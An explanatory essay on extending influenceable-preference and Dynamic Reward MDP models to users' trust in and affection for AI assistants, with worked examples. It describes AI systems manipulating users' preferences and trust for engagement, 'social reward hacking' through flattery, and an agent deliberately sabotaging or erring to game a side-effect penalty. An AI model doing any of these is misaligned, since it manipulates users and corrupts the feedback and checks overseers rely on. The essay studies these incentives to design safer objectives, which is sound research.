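# Applying influenceable-preference models to trust and affection

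## Preferences, trust and affection as things an AI can change

Influenceable-preference models describe mathematically how an AI system's actions change what its user wants. Researchers developed several of them for recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, product or post, and in some versions the system is penalized for shifting a user's preferences. Chatbots and AI assistants can also change how people feel about the system itself. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day may come to trust it or grow fond of it, and it is an open question whether these models can account for those changes.

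In an invented case, Ines is buying a used car and is set on a big petrol estate. One evening she asks an AI assistant to compare three listings. The assistant asks what she will use the car for, and she says mostly for driving across town to see her father, who has just had an operation. It compares the estate's running costs with those of a small electric car, and points out that the mileage in one advert is lower than the mileage on an old service record. Ines rings the seller, who admits the discrepancy. Before she closes the laptop, the assistant asks how her father is getting on. By then she wants the small car, and she would let the assistant pick her loan without checking the sums. The next evening she opens the app again with nothing in particular to ask.

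*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a "cognitive state", written θ, which includes anything inside the person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ines's new taste in cars, her trust and her fondness all fit this definition. But the definition is so broad that it gives no guidance on how to treat each of them. This becomes a problem when people ask how far she has moved, compared with what, and whether the assistant should be penalized for it.

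### A conversation as a decision problem

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a model of choices made one after another. At each step the world is in some *state*, which for the assistant includes the listings, the service record and everything typed so far. The assistant then takes an *action*, such as asking a question, showing a cost table or giving a warning. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. A *policy* is the rule the assistant uses to pick its actions, and it could include "ask what the purchase is for before comparing prices". The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over that horizon.

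The horizon can change which action earns the assistant more. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the assistant earns a point for each listing Ines opens. If it shows her estates straight away, it earns 1 point per step. If it asks a question first, it earns nothing for that step, but its later suggestions suit her better and earn 1.5 points per step on average. Asking the question earns less over two steps (1.5 points against 2), the same over three, and more over four (4.5 against 4). The total doesn't show whether the question helped Ines or only made her easier to persuade.

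The assistant can log which listings Ines opens, but it can't directly observe what she wants. Modellers call this hidden part of the state the *latent state* and estimate it from behaviour. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers and each item as a matching list. Multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the results gives the item's value to that user. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose Ines starts with a weight of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on low running costs. An estate that scores 0.9 on size and 0.3 on running costs is then worth 0.78 to her, and an electric car that scores 0.2 and 0.9 is worth 0.34. If her weights change to 0.3 and 0.7, the estate is worth 0.48 and the electric car 0.69. The modellers assume that they know how preferences lead to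 choices, and they work back from the choices to the weights.

Those weights describe only cars, so they cannot represent trust in whoever recommended the cars. The 2022 paper allows for preferences to be one part of a larger internal state, but its method does not explicitly model the other parts. This could distort the inference. If Ines opens the electric listing because she trusts whoever put it at the top, an analyst using this method will attribute her choice to a preference for electric cars.

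The recommender models grew out of a concern about long horizons. Companies had begun to train recommenders by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with long-run engagement as the reward. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because there is more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with lukewarm ones. A system rewarded for engagement over many steps therefore gains by making its users easier to satisfy. In the 2022 simulations, such a recommender drove the preferences of a whole cohort to one spot, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues conceded that no one had yet measured how often this happens to real users. They proposed penalizing shifts that stray from ones the designers regard as safe. The 2024 paper instead lets the reward function itself change with θ, in a model called a Dynamic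 Reward MDP.

### States that name someone

Ines would still like small cars if she lost the assistant, and she could explain that preference to a dealer who had never heard of the assistant. But if she switched to a different assistant from another company, she would have to decide again whether to trust it. Her trust is a *relational state*, which is a state of a person that is about a particular other party and can't be described without naming that party.

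Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, draw on a related idea from social psychology. A relationship would lose its character if either participant were replaced, each side's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, and past interactions carry over into later ones. In their account, the person's perception of the relationship is mainly what matters, and the AI need not feel anything. They also note that some social media users talk about "The Algorithm" as if it were a person, but most feel no deep tie to it. That may be why people who model recommenders have mostly been able to leave out relational states. Kirk and colleagues discuss the connection between the two subjects and cite the 2024 model, but they do not formally model trust or affection. They call for frameworks that can formalise AI influence on people.

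Even the change in what Ines wants may not be a change in preference, because she may just have found out what the petrol would cost. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and a belief is a view of how things are, which can be true or false. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to count a mere change of belief about the world as a change in the reward function. They also doubt that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can fully separate the two.

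Trust falls on both sides of that line. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. That expectation depends on how the truster sees the other party's ability, integrity (sticking to principles the truster accepts) and benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, profit aside). The mileage catch is evidence of ability, the frank cost comparison looks like integrity, and the question about her father looks like benevolence. But a chatbot can easily produce a kind question, so the question is weak evidence of real benevolence. Ability is also specific to a domain, and Ines has seen the assistant compare two documents but never price a loan.

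Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, offer a way to put a number on that kind of mistake. In their model a person entertains several pictures of what the AI might be like, each with some probability, and trust rises with the overall probability the person gives to the AI's doing a particular job properly. Here is how it might go for Ines, with illustrative numbers:

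- She allows for a careful assistant, which gets loan sums right 95% of the time, and a glib one, which gets them right half the time. At even odds between them, she expects correct sums 72.5% of the time.
- She thinks a careful assistant would spot the mileage problem with probability 0.8 and a glib one with probability 0.2. After the catch she puts 0.8 on "careful", and her expectation rises to 86%.
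- In fact the assistant gets loans right 60% of the time, so she is 26 percentage points too confident.

Zahedi and colleagues count trust as appropriate when the person's probability equals the true one. This is calibrated trust, meaning that its level matches how reliable the trusted party is. Ines was not necessarily foolish to miss this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which has good evidence behind it, from well-grounded trust, in which the trusted party is trustworthy. Her trust may well be justified without being well-grounded.

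On what philosophers call risk-assessment views, trusting someone amounts to seeing little risk in relying on them. The philosopher Annette Baier (1991) disagrees in *Trust*, arguing that trust is feeling, belief and intention all at once. She illustrates this with a John Updike story in which Harold, a three-year-old, jumps into a swimming pool because his father has promised to catch him. The father misses, pulls him out, and is slapped by Harold's furious mother. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother. If trust were only a prediction, he would seem to have it backwards, since his father has just let him down and his mother can be counted on to attack anyone who endangers him, much like what Baier calls "a well-programmed robot". Baier explains that trusting someone means giving them discretion over one's welfare, and the benefit of the doubt when something goes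 unexpectedly wrong. Harold's father had shown him affection, and his failure was one of competence.

Karen Jones, in a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that the optimism in trust limits the conclusions people will draw about those they trust, which is how they end up fooled. If Jones is right, the loan example overstates how well Ines would update her beliefs. Once she trusts the assistant, she may read its next mistake as a glitch, so that evidence that should lower the 86% does not. Jones later gave up her view that trust is optimism about the other's goodwill, because every reading of "goodwill" she could find was either too narrow or so broad that it covered any positive motive. Her point about selective interpretation does not obviously depend on that view.

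A further worry is whether anyone can trust software at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses the example of a chair, which we rely on but few philosophers would say we trust. For Baier, people can feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down, but only disappointed when their alarm clock breaks. But Mayer and colleagues require only that the truster perceive the other party as acting with volition, and Ines may well see the assistant that way after that evening. It seems safest to define trust as a willingness to rely on another party under uncertainty, usually resting partly on beliefs about its ability, integrity and goodwill. Those beliefs can be wrong, and the trust itself can make them hard to correct.

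Affection is caring about another party and valuing contact with it for its own sake. Ines's fondness may be based partly on a false belief, such as that the assistant was worried about her father, and learning the truth might or might not weaken it. But the fondness itself has no obvious truth value. A friend could call it unwise or out of proportion, but could not calculate how far it is from the right amount, as one can by subtracting 60% from 86%.

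People who are attached to something seek closeness to it and are distressed by separation. Kirk and colleagues begin with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot, talked to it for hours without a break and began to feel addicted. They also cite users of companion apps who were distressed when a service went down for routine maintenance, and others who grieved when a service closed for good. If Ines found her app down tomorrow and calmly read a book instead, she would be fond of it but not attached. Reloading the page until midnight would show attachment, which she could feel even if she had stopped enjoying the chats.

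### Where relational states part company with tastes

Models built around tastes have trouble with relational states partly because the AI is both the cause of the state and its object. When a recommender nudges Ines towards electric cars, the cars do not change. When the assistant's conduct raises her trust, that same conduct is part of what she is judging, and it may be excellent evidence, since the mileage really was wrong. So a rise in trust can come from manipulation or from good work, and its size does not show which. Relational states can also distort the ratings developers rely on, because a fond user may grade leniently. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI shapes both a person's preferences and the perceptions behind their feedback. They define "social reward hacking" as an AI using social cues to shape these preferences and perceptions in ways that increase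 short-term reward, such as longer chats or better ratings, but undermine the person's long-term well-being.

Another is that the state may not exist before contact. Ines had views about cars long before she opened the app, so it makes sense to ask how far they have changed. But she had no history with this assistant. On Mayer and colleagues' account, she had a general propensity to trust, which is a fairly stable trait not directed at anyone in particular, and perhaps some hearsay. Measuring the change in her trust requires a starting value, and the answer depends on which one is chosen: zero, her propensity, or the trust she would have placed in whoever she would have asked instead. A starting value for affection is even harder to choose.

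The remaining feature is that cooperation often requires some trust. A video site can serve a person whose tastes never change, but an assistant can do much less for a user who will not trust it at all. Without any trust, Ines would not have mentioned her father or rung the seller, and the mileage warning would not have helped her. A rule that held trust at zero would have kept the assistant from being useful.

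The claim is limited to "often" because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, people cooperate without trust when outside controls remove the risk or when little is at stake. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, some of whom kept using systems they did not think reliable. One woman's chatbot promised her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that, on balance, it had made her more capable. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in some investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." These are self-reports from a small group, and because the researchers recruited daily users, anyone who had given up after a bad failure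 would be missing. Even so, a modeller who inferred trust from continued use would be wrong about the medical student.

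## How the preference-shift penalty works, and what it does to trust

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares two scores for each item a user picks. One is based on the user's current preferences, and the other on the preferences the user would have had if events had followed a course the designers accept as harmless. A gap between the scores counts against the recommender. In simulation, this restrains a system that would otherwise shift users' preferences. When applied to trust instead of preferences, the same formulas reward an AI for raising trust, whether or not it is deserved, and the penalty becomes a bonus when trust falls.

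Nobody appears to have published a version of the penalty for trust or affection, even since 2025, so the calculations below for those states apply the 2022 definitions to illustrative numbers.

### From clicks to a penalty

At each step the recommender shows a short list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues write the user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and the chosen item as xₜ. They call the dot product uₜ·xₜ the *engagement* at that step. It is the same multiply-and-add calculation that gave 0.78 as the estate's value for Ines.

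The recommender has a record of slates and choices but not of u, so the method needs a *choice model*, a rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume the conditional logit, which is standard in economics. It makes the probability of picking an item proportional to e raised to the power of β times the item's engagement, with an adjustment for how much of the slate that kind of item takes up. When β is zero the user ignores engagement, and when it is high the user nearly always takes the most engaging item on offer.

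Designers then train a neural network on past slates and choices, so nobody has to specify in advance how tastes change. The network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, the choice model converts that into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users did. Once trained, the network can simulate a user. Designers give it a slate from a recommender they have not deployed, sample a choice, add both to the history and repeat. A second network estimates a user's starting preferences from later choices, so designers can also estimate how the same person's tastes would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

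They need that estimate because the penalty compares actual tastes with hypothetical ones. Carroll and colleagues used two safe shifts. In one, preferences stay where they started. In the other, they drift as they would under a recommender that fills its slates at random, a rough substitute for a person who could look through everything and choose freely. (Neither carries over easily to a relationship that did not exist before the AI arrived.) With sₜ for the safe preferences, the distance between the shift a recommender causes and the safe one is

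D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

where E means the expected value and Σₜ means adding up over all steps. Suppose Ines's weights have moved from size towards running costs, and she clicks the electric car. It is worth 0.69 to her now and would have been worth 0.34 under her old weights, so that click adds 0.35 to D. Had her tastes stayed put, she would have clicked the estate, worth 0.78 by either reckoning, and added nothing.

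The training objective is engagement minus a weighted D for each safe shift. Every D contains the engagement term, so the objective simplifies to a weighted sum of engagement scores for the same choices, measured by current preferences, initial preferences and random-recommender preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each D from engagement and multiplying the result by three.

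### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues simulated all their users so that they could check their estimates against true preferences, which can't be observed in real people. Each preference and each item is a direction, represented as a point on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two point the same way. Users' preferences initially clustered around 130°. Their decisiveness, β, had two peaks, 1 near 80° and 4 near 270°. More decisive users yield more engagement, so a recommender could gain by moving users' preferences to 270°. The simulated users also tended to adopt preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy, given what they had recently seen.

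The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each. In what Carroll and colleagues call oracle training, the recommender learned directly on the simulated users. In the more realistic version, it learned on the neural network's imitation of them. The table gives total engagement over a history, scored under each set of preferences and always measured on the simulated users, not the imitation.

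| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty, oracle training | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty, oracle training | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty, oracle training | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty, learned simulator | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
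| Reinforcement learning, penalty, learned simulator | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement as measured by people's current preferences, but the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. With the penalty, that value became positive and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. This is a drop of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

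The jump in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The result from the learned simulator is stronger evidence, because the recommender never trained on the true simulated users and the gain persisted despite the network's errors. The network estimated a score of 15.15 for the penalized recommender, close to the true 15.52, but 7.17 for the unpenalized one, more than double the true 3.36. Designers who relied on these estimates would have ranked the two correctly, but the larger error was for the recommender they would most need to detect.

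Carroll and colleagues also built the environment so that a long-horizon system could gain from shifting people's preferences, and they say real settings may differ.

### Putting trust in the place of taste

A number between 0 and 1 represents Ines's trust in the assistant. Each recommendation is worth that number times its value to her at full trust. She gets three recommendations in a row, each worth 1 at full trust. Her trust starts at 0.6 and stays there on both safe courses, but policy A raises it and policy B lowers it.

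| Policy | Trust at each step | Engagement | D | Two safe-shift scores | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.4 | +0.6 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| No change | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

D is supposed to be a distance, but it is negative for B, so a designer who used it to flag suspicious policies would not flag B. The objective still ranks B last, but only because B loses engagement. It ranks A first because A gains 0.6 in engagement and the penalty removes two thirds of that, or 0.4, leaving 0.2.

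Heavier weights don't help, because no combined weight w on the two distances makes 0.6 the best level of trust to stay at. A scores 0.6 × (1 − w) more than no change. Raising trust scores best if w is below 1, and destroying it scores best if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, what happens to trust doesn't affect the score.

The measure works for tastes because a shift in tastes changes what people pick. In the simulation, all preferences had the same length and could differ only in direction. If the recommender turns a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and the user then picks perfectly matching items, those items score 1 by the new preferences and −0.77 by the old ones. The safe-shift scores therefore fall sharply, and D grows by 1.77 at each step. If trust is a single number, a change in trust affects only the length of the preference vector. When Ines's trust halves, the estate drops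 from 0.78 to 0.39 and the electric car from 0.34 to 0.17. The estate still scores higher, so she makes the same pick as before and the safe-shift scores don't change.

That is exactly true only when the items are equally good, or when she always takes the best one. Under the logit model she sometimes takes the worse one, but she does so less often as her trust rises, because higher trust widens the difference between them. With β at 4, she picks the estate 74% of the time at a trust of 0.6 and 83% of the time at 0.9. The estate is also the better car by her baseline scores, so the two safe-shift terms rise from 0.80 to 0.85 per step. These terms were meant to hold the AI back, but here they give it a small extra reason to raise her trust.

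### Measuring the gap in trust itself

An obvious repair is to measure how far trust has moved, whether up or down, instead of what the chosen item is worth. There is a precedent in research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI makes to its surroundings while doing a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits such penalties into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it, which can count only losses or any difference. The paper's main measure counts only losses in the AI's ability to reach different states, while the one in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) counts changes in either direction.

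Applied to trust, the absolute version gives A and B the same distance, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. Subtracting twice that distance from engagement gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0, while no change scores 1.8. No change therefore scores highest, which the original penalty could not achieve, provided the weight is large enough. In this example the weight must exceed 1, because each extra unit of trust brings one unit of engagement. If the recommendations were worth 3 apiece, it would have to exceed 3. Designers would need to know how much engagement trust brings, which will differ from user to user.

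A hard limit needs no exchange rate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes one for preferences. It compares a person's expected preference state under the AI's policy with the expected state under a baseline policy, and caps the gap both at each step and in total over time. The paper has no variable for trust. One could easily be added to the formula, but two problems would follow. First, the formula compares averages, so a policy equally likely to raise or lower Ines's trust by 0.3 has a gap of zero. Second, Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits distance from the baseline. With a cap of 0.25, policy A breaks the rule at its third step, even though it has never moved trust by more than 0.1 at a time, while a sudden jump of 0.2 is allowed.

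Absolute penalties can also give an agent a reason to sabotage its own work. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The baseline was what would happen if the agent did nothing, so in the baseline the vase broke. Under every version of the penalty that counted absolute differences, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because an intact vase continued to differ from the baseline.

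Ines's assistant could face the same incentive. Suppose it catches the false mileage and her trust rises from 0.6 to 0.9, with ten exchanges still to come. At a weight of 2, the extra trust adds 0.6 to the penalty and 0.3 to engagement in each exchange. The assistant would therefore gain 3 points over the ten exchanges by making one deliberate mistake that returned her trust to 0.6. Krakovna and colleagues removed the incentive by changing the baseline, so that each action is compared with doing nothing at that moment and the agent is penalized for a change only once. They also warn that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only losses does.

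That warning is serious for trust. Ines thought the assistant had an 86% chance of getting loan sums right, when the real figure was 60%. If the assistant tells her its actual record, her trust should fall by 26 points, and an absolute penalty would be as large for that fall as for a 26-point rise caused by flattery. A one-sided penalty that counts only rises would not penalize the honest disclosure, but it would still penalize the assistant for trust it had earned.

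What seems to be missing is the assistant's reliability. Replace the baseline of 0.6 with its true success rate, and the distance becomes a measure of miscalibration:

- If the success rate is 0.9, policy A builds up a total error of 0.3, no change 0.9 and policy B 1.5.
- If it is 0.3, the totals for A and B swap places, and B is now the policy that brings Ines closer to the truth.

Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule that comes close to this. A policy must not be expected to increase the factual error in beliefs that feed into someone's preferences. The mileage warning increased Ines's error about how often the assistant gets loan sums right from 12.5 points to 26. If the rule covers beliefs about the assistant, this increase counts as a failure, even though the warning was true. Had the assistant been right about loans 95% of the time, the same warning would have cut her error from 22.5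 points to 9. The belief state in their model covers only the outside world and the person's own circumstances, though, so a modeller would have to add beliefs about the AI. Someone would also have to measure how good the assistant is at loans. Measuring ability is feasible, but it is much less clear what one would measure for benevolence.

### Splitting trust into parts

Another fix keeps the 2022 distance but treats trust as a vector, so that its direction can change as well as its length. A natural choice is one dimension per domain. Suppose Ines starts with a trust of 0.8 for documents and 0.4 for loans. She can take one piece of help at a time, and each piece is worth 1 at full trust.

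If the assistant leaves her trust alone, she asks about documents, and the three scores add up to 2.4. If it talks her loan trust up to 0.9, she asks about the loan instead, which is worth 0.9 to her now but only 0.4 by each safe shift, for a total of 1.7. D is 0.5, and the change scores worse on the objective, just as a shift in taste would. But if the assistant raises both kinds of trust by a tenth, to 0.88 and 0.44, she still asks about documents and the total rises to 2.48. The split therefore detects uneven changes in trust but not changes that affect both kinds alike.

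The same holds if trust is split into ability, integrity and benevolence. What a task demands of the helper is then a natural counterpart to the item vector. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) suggests that ability may matter most for technical jobs and integrity for ethically charged ones. The dot product of Ines's trust with those demands would then stand in for engagement. How much this helps depends on whether the components change separately in real people.

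The components of trust sometimes move separately. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults that a new chatbot was either American or Chinese, and asked how far they trusted it before they had used it. The Chinese label lowered "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but trust in the chatbot's competence did not change. Answers about benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers stopped treating them as separate, and a vector with those two dimensions would be close to a single number.

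Flattery seems to cause the general kind of change. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who interacted with a sycophantic model reported more trust in both its performance and its morals. If the two rise roughly in proportion, the 2022 distance rewards flattery however many dimensions trust has. Combining the repairs would fix this by measuring the absolute error of each component against what the AI deserves, but would keep little of the original distance.

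### When the state is affection

Trust multiplies the value of a recommendation, but affection is probably better modelled as an added term, since a person who is fond of the assistant gets something out of the contact whatever it contains. Suppose Ines has three exchanges, each worth 0.5 to her for its content and 0.1 for the contact itself. A warm manner raises the value of contact to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4. Engagement goes from 1.8 to 2.4, D is +0.6, the safe-shift scores stay at 3.6, and the objective rises from 5.4 to 6.0. The totals and the incentive are the same as for policy A.

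Affection is even harder to detect than trust. A rise in trust makes choices among listings more consistent, but affection adds the same amount to every listing, and that amount cancels out of the logit formula. Ines could therefore become devoted to the assistant without any change in which cars she clicks.

An absolute distance, or a cap like Kanwal and Tran's, can be calculated for affection as it can for trust. Developers could then adjust how strongly an AI seeks a relationship with people, as experimenters did over 20 daily sessions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). But the calibration repair has no equivalent for affection, because there is no correct level of fondness to compare against, and a rule about factual error would cover only the beliefs behind the fondness.

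Kanwal and Tran propose asking instead whether the person, looking back at the end, would rather things had gone differently. A fond person will often say no, partly because they are fond.

It may also be difficult to restrain affection without restraining trust. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, about half of whom had used large language models. The users' answers fell into two groups, which the researchers named closeness and reliance. In the first analysis these correlated at 0.774. Some statistical criteria favoured treating these as a single factor, and the researchers kept them separate partly on theoretical grounds. The survey compared different people at one moment, so closeness and reliance need not rise together within one person. If they do, a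 penalty on closeness will also discourage the good work that makes people rely on an assistant.

### What the choice model would have to become

All of these repairs assume that someone can estimate trust and affection. The 2022 method estimates preferences from choices, but the choice model it assumes makes this impossible for trust. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, restates a well-known limit of logit models, which is that choices identify the values behind them only up to a common scale. Ines's choices therefore reveal only the product of β and trust. A trust of 0.9 with a β of 4 predicts the same clicks as a trust of 0.6 with a β of 6, so her clicks can't distinguish greater trust in the assistant from closer attention.

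Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model tended to predict users' choices less accurately, and suggested using prediction accuracy to find better models. That check can't detect this error, because both explanations predict every click equally well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices, and report that this caused no trouble in their experiment, where the network represented preferences as directions on a circle, which have no length to confuse with β.

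We can solve this problem by including choices whose value is not multiplied by trust in the assistant. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues required users to choose something from the slate, though they mention that one could add an option to choose nothing. Hess points out, in discussing cost, that a coefficient is no longer a scale parameter if it multiplies only part of the value.

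Suppose Ines can ask a dealer instead, and the dealer's suggestion is worth 0.4 to her however she feels about the assistant. The estate is worth 0.78 times her trust, so she should stay with the assistant as long as her trust is above about 0.51. Her choice now shows whether her trust is above that level. The old distance also detects some changes in trust. If her trust falls from 0.6 to 0.4, she goes to the dealer, and each safe-shift score drops from 0.47 to 0.40. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change what she does, and the objective still rewards it.

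A modeller would learn more from decisions about checking, because they depend on what is at stake. Say that Ines accepts a calculation for a small loan unchecked, and that she saves 1 unit of effort if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. She should accept it if she thinks it at least 80% likely to be right. For a large loan, where she would lose 10 if it were wrong, the threshold is about 91%. If she thinks each calculation is 86% likely to be right, she accepts the small loan's and checks the large one's, and a modeller who sees both decisions can place her trust between 80% and 91%. This fits the definition of trust much better than clicks do, but the modeller has to record the stakes and notice when people check, which they may do on paper or by ringing a friend.

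How far someone is persuaded is a poor substitute for these signs. In the second part of their experiment, Liu and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each participant's opinion for three rounds. Participants moved an average of about 10 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. The national label had no detectable effect on this shift, although it had lowered their human-like trust beforehand. A model that inferred trust from the size of the shift would have missed that difference in trust.

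For affection, the informative choice is whether to open the app with nothing to ask, but even that is ambiguous. Someone who opens it at midnight may enjoy the company, may be attached to it but no longer enjoy it much, or may have remembered a question about the loan. A modeller would have to ask people how they felt as well as record what they did.

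## Changing reward functions, and where trust and affection fit in them

The 2022 penalty requires designers to say in advance which preferences are safe to judge by. Carroll and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2024 with the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which lists every way a person might come to evaluate the AI's actions and leaves open which of those evaluations should count. Trust can be modeled in two ways, depending on whether it changes only what a person does or also how they rate what they get. Affection changes what the person wants, so it has to be modeled as a change in the reward function.

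No published DR-MDP seems to focus on trust in an AI or affection for it, though one of the 2024 examples involves lost trust. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the model, mention people who depend emotionally on AI therapists and partners, but only to explain why preference change matters. The calculations about Ines therefore apply the published definitions to illustrative numbers.

### One person, several reward functions

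A DR-MDP, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, keeps the world states S and the AI's actions A of an ordinary Markov decision process and changes the rest:

- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in.
- T, the transition function, now gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next world state.
- R_θ replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each θ, and each scores any action in any situation.

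T includes the AI's influence on the person, because the AI's actions help determine which θ comes next. Each R_θ covers every situation, so a person in one state of mind can also score how the AI treats them in another, much as a sober man can tell his friends what to do if he gets drunk.

The main example in the 2024 paper is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, even for times when he is a believer. Bob the believer scores the content at 100 and inaction at −100. The best policy under natural Bob's reward function is therefore never to show the content, while the best under the believer's is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call this situation *normatively ambiguous*,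 meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

To say that the system influenced Bob, we need a baseline. The paper uses the inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of θ under that policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the influence. It also counts side effects, while earlier definitions were based on whether a system could gain by controlling the reward function directly.

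Under this definition, almost any effect on a relational state counts as influence. Ines would never come to trust an assistant that did nothing, so if trust is part of θ, even the true warning about the mileage was influence. The definition does not separate good influence from bad. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that she has asked a question.

### Eight ways to add up the scores

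Choosing a policy requires deciding which reward function scores each step. The 2024 paper compares eight rules for this. The last column gives the best policy for Bob if he starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the reward function of that moment | Always show conspiracies |
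| Final reward | Every step by the reward function he ends up with | Always show conspiracies |
| Initial reward | Every step by the reward function he started with | Do nothing |
| Natural-shift reward | Each step by the reward functions he would have had at that step under inaction | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that keep the natural reward evolution | Do nothing |
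| Myopic reward | The current step only, by the current reward function | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Accepts policies that every reward function rates at least as highly as inaction, then drops any that another accepted policy beats for one function without losing for the rest | Do nothing |

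Over three steps, showing conspiracies earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, while doing nothing earns 30. Under final reward, showing conspiracies scores higher than doing nothing after even a single step, because the believer it creates scores that step at 100, while natural Bob would have scored doing nothing at 10.

Optimizing initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out natural. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him one, and pushes him back if he stops believing by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Optimizing initial reward can also drive people away from where they began. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. The best policy under his initial reward function encourages him to become one, and he then rates his life at −10 per step. Similarly, a man who signs up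 for a companion app because he wants to fall in love could become attached, as he wanted, and be miserable.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Its first condition, *unambiguous desirability*, requires EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where π is the policy, π_noop is the inaction policy, and EU_θ is the expected total score under the reward function R_θ. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody would do better by walking away. It also extends a test from the philosophy of nudging. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and asked for agreement both before and after.

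The test can permit influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an AI may push Taylor towards either job. For Bob, though, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so the rule would often recommend it. Inaction does always meet the first condition, but the second rules it out whenever another policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

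Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

### The same mathematics for Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she will be too tired to want a nudge. Apart from the names, this DR-MDP is identical to Bob's.

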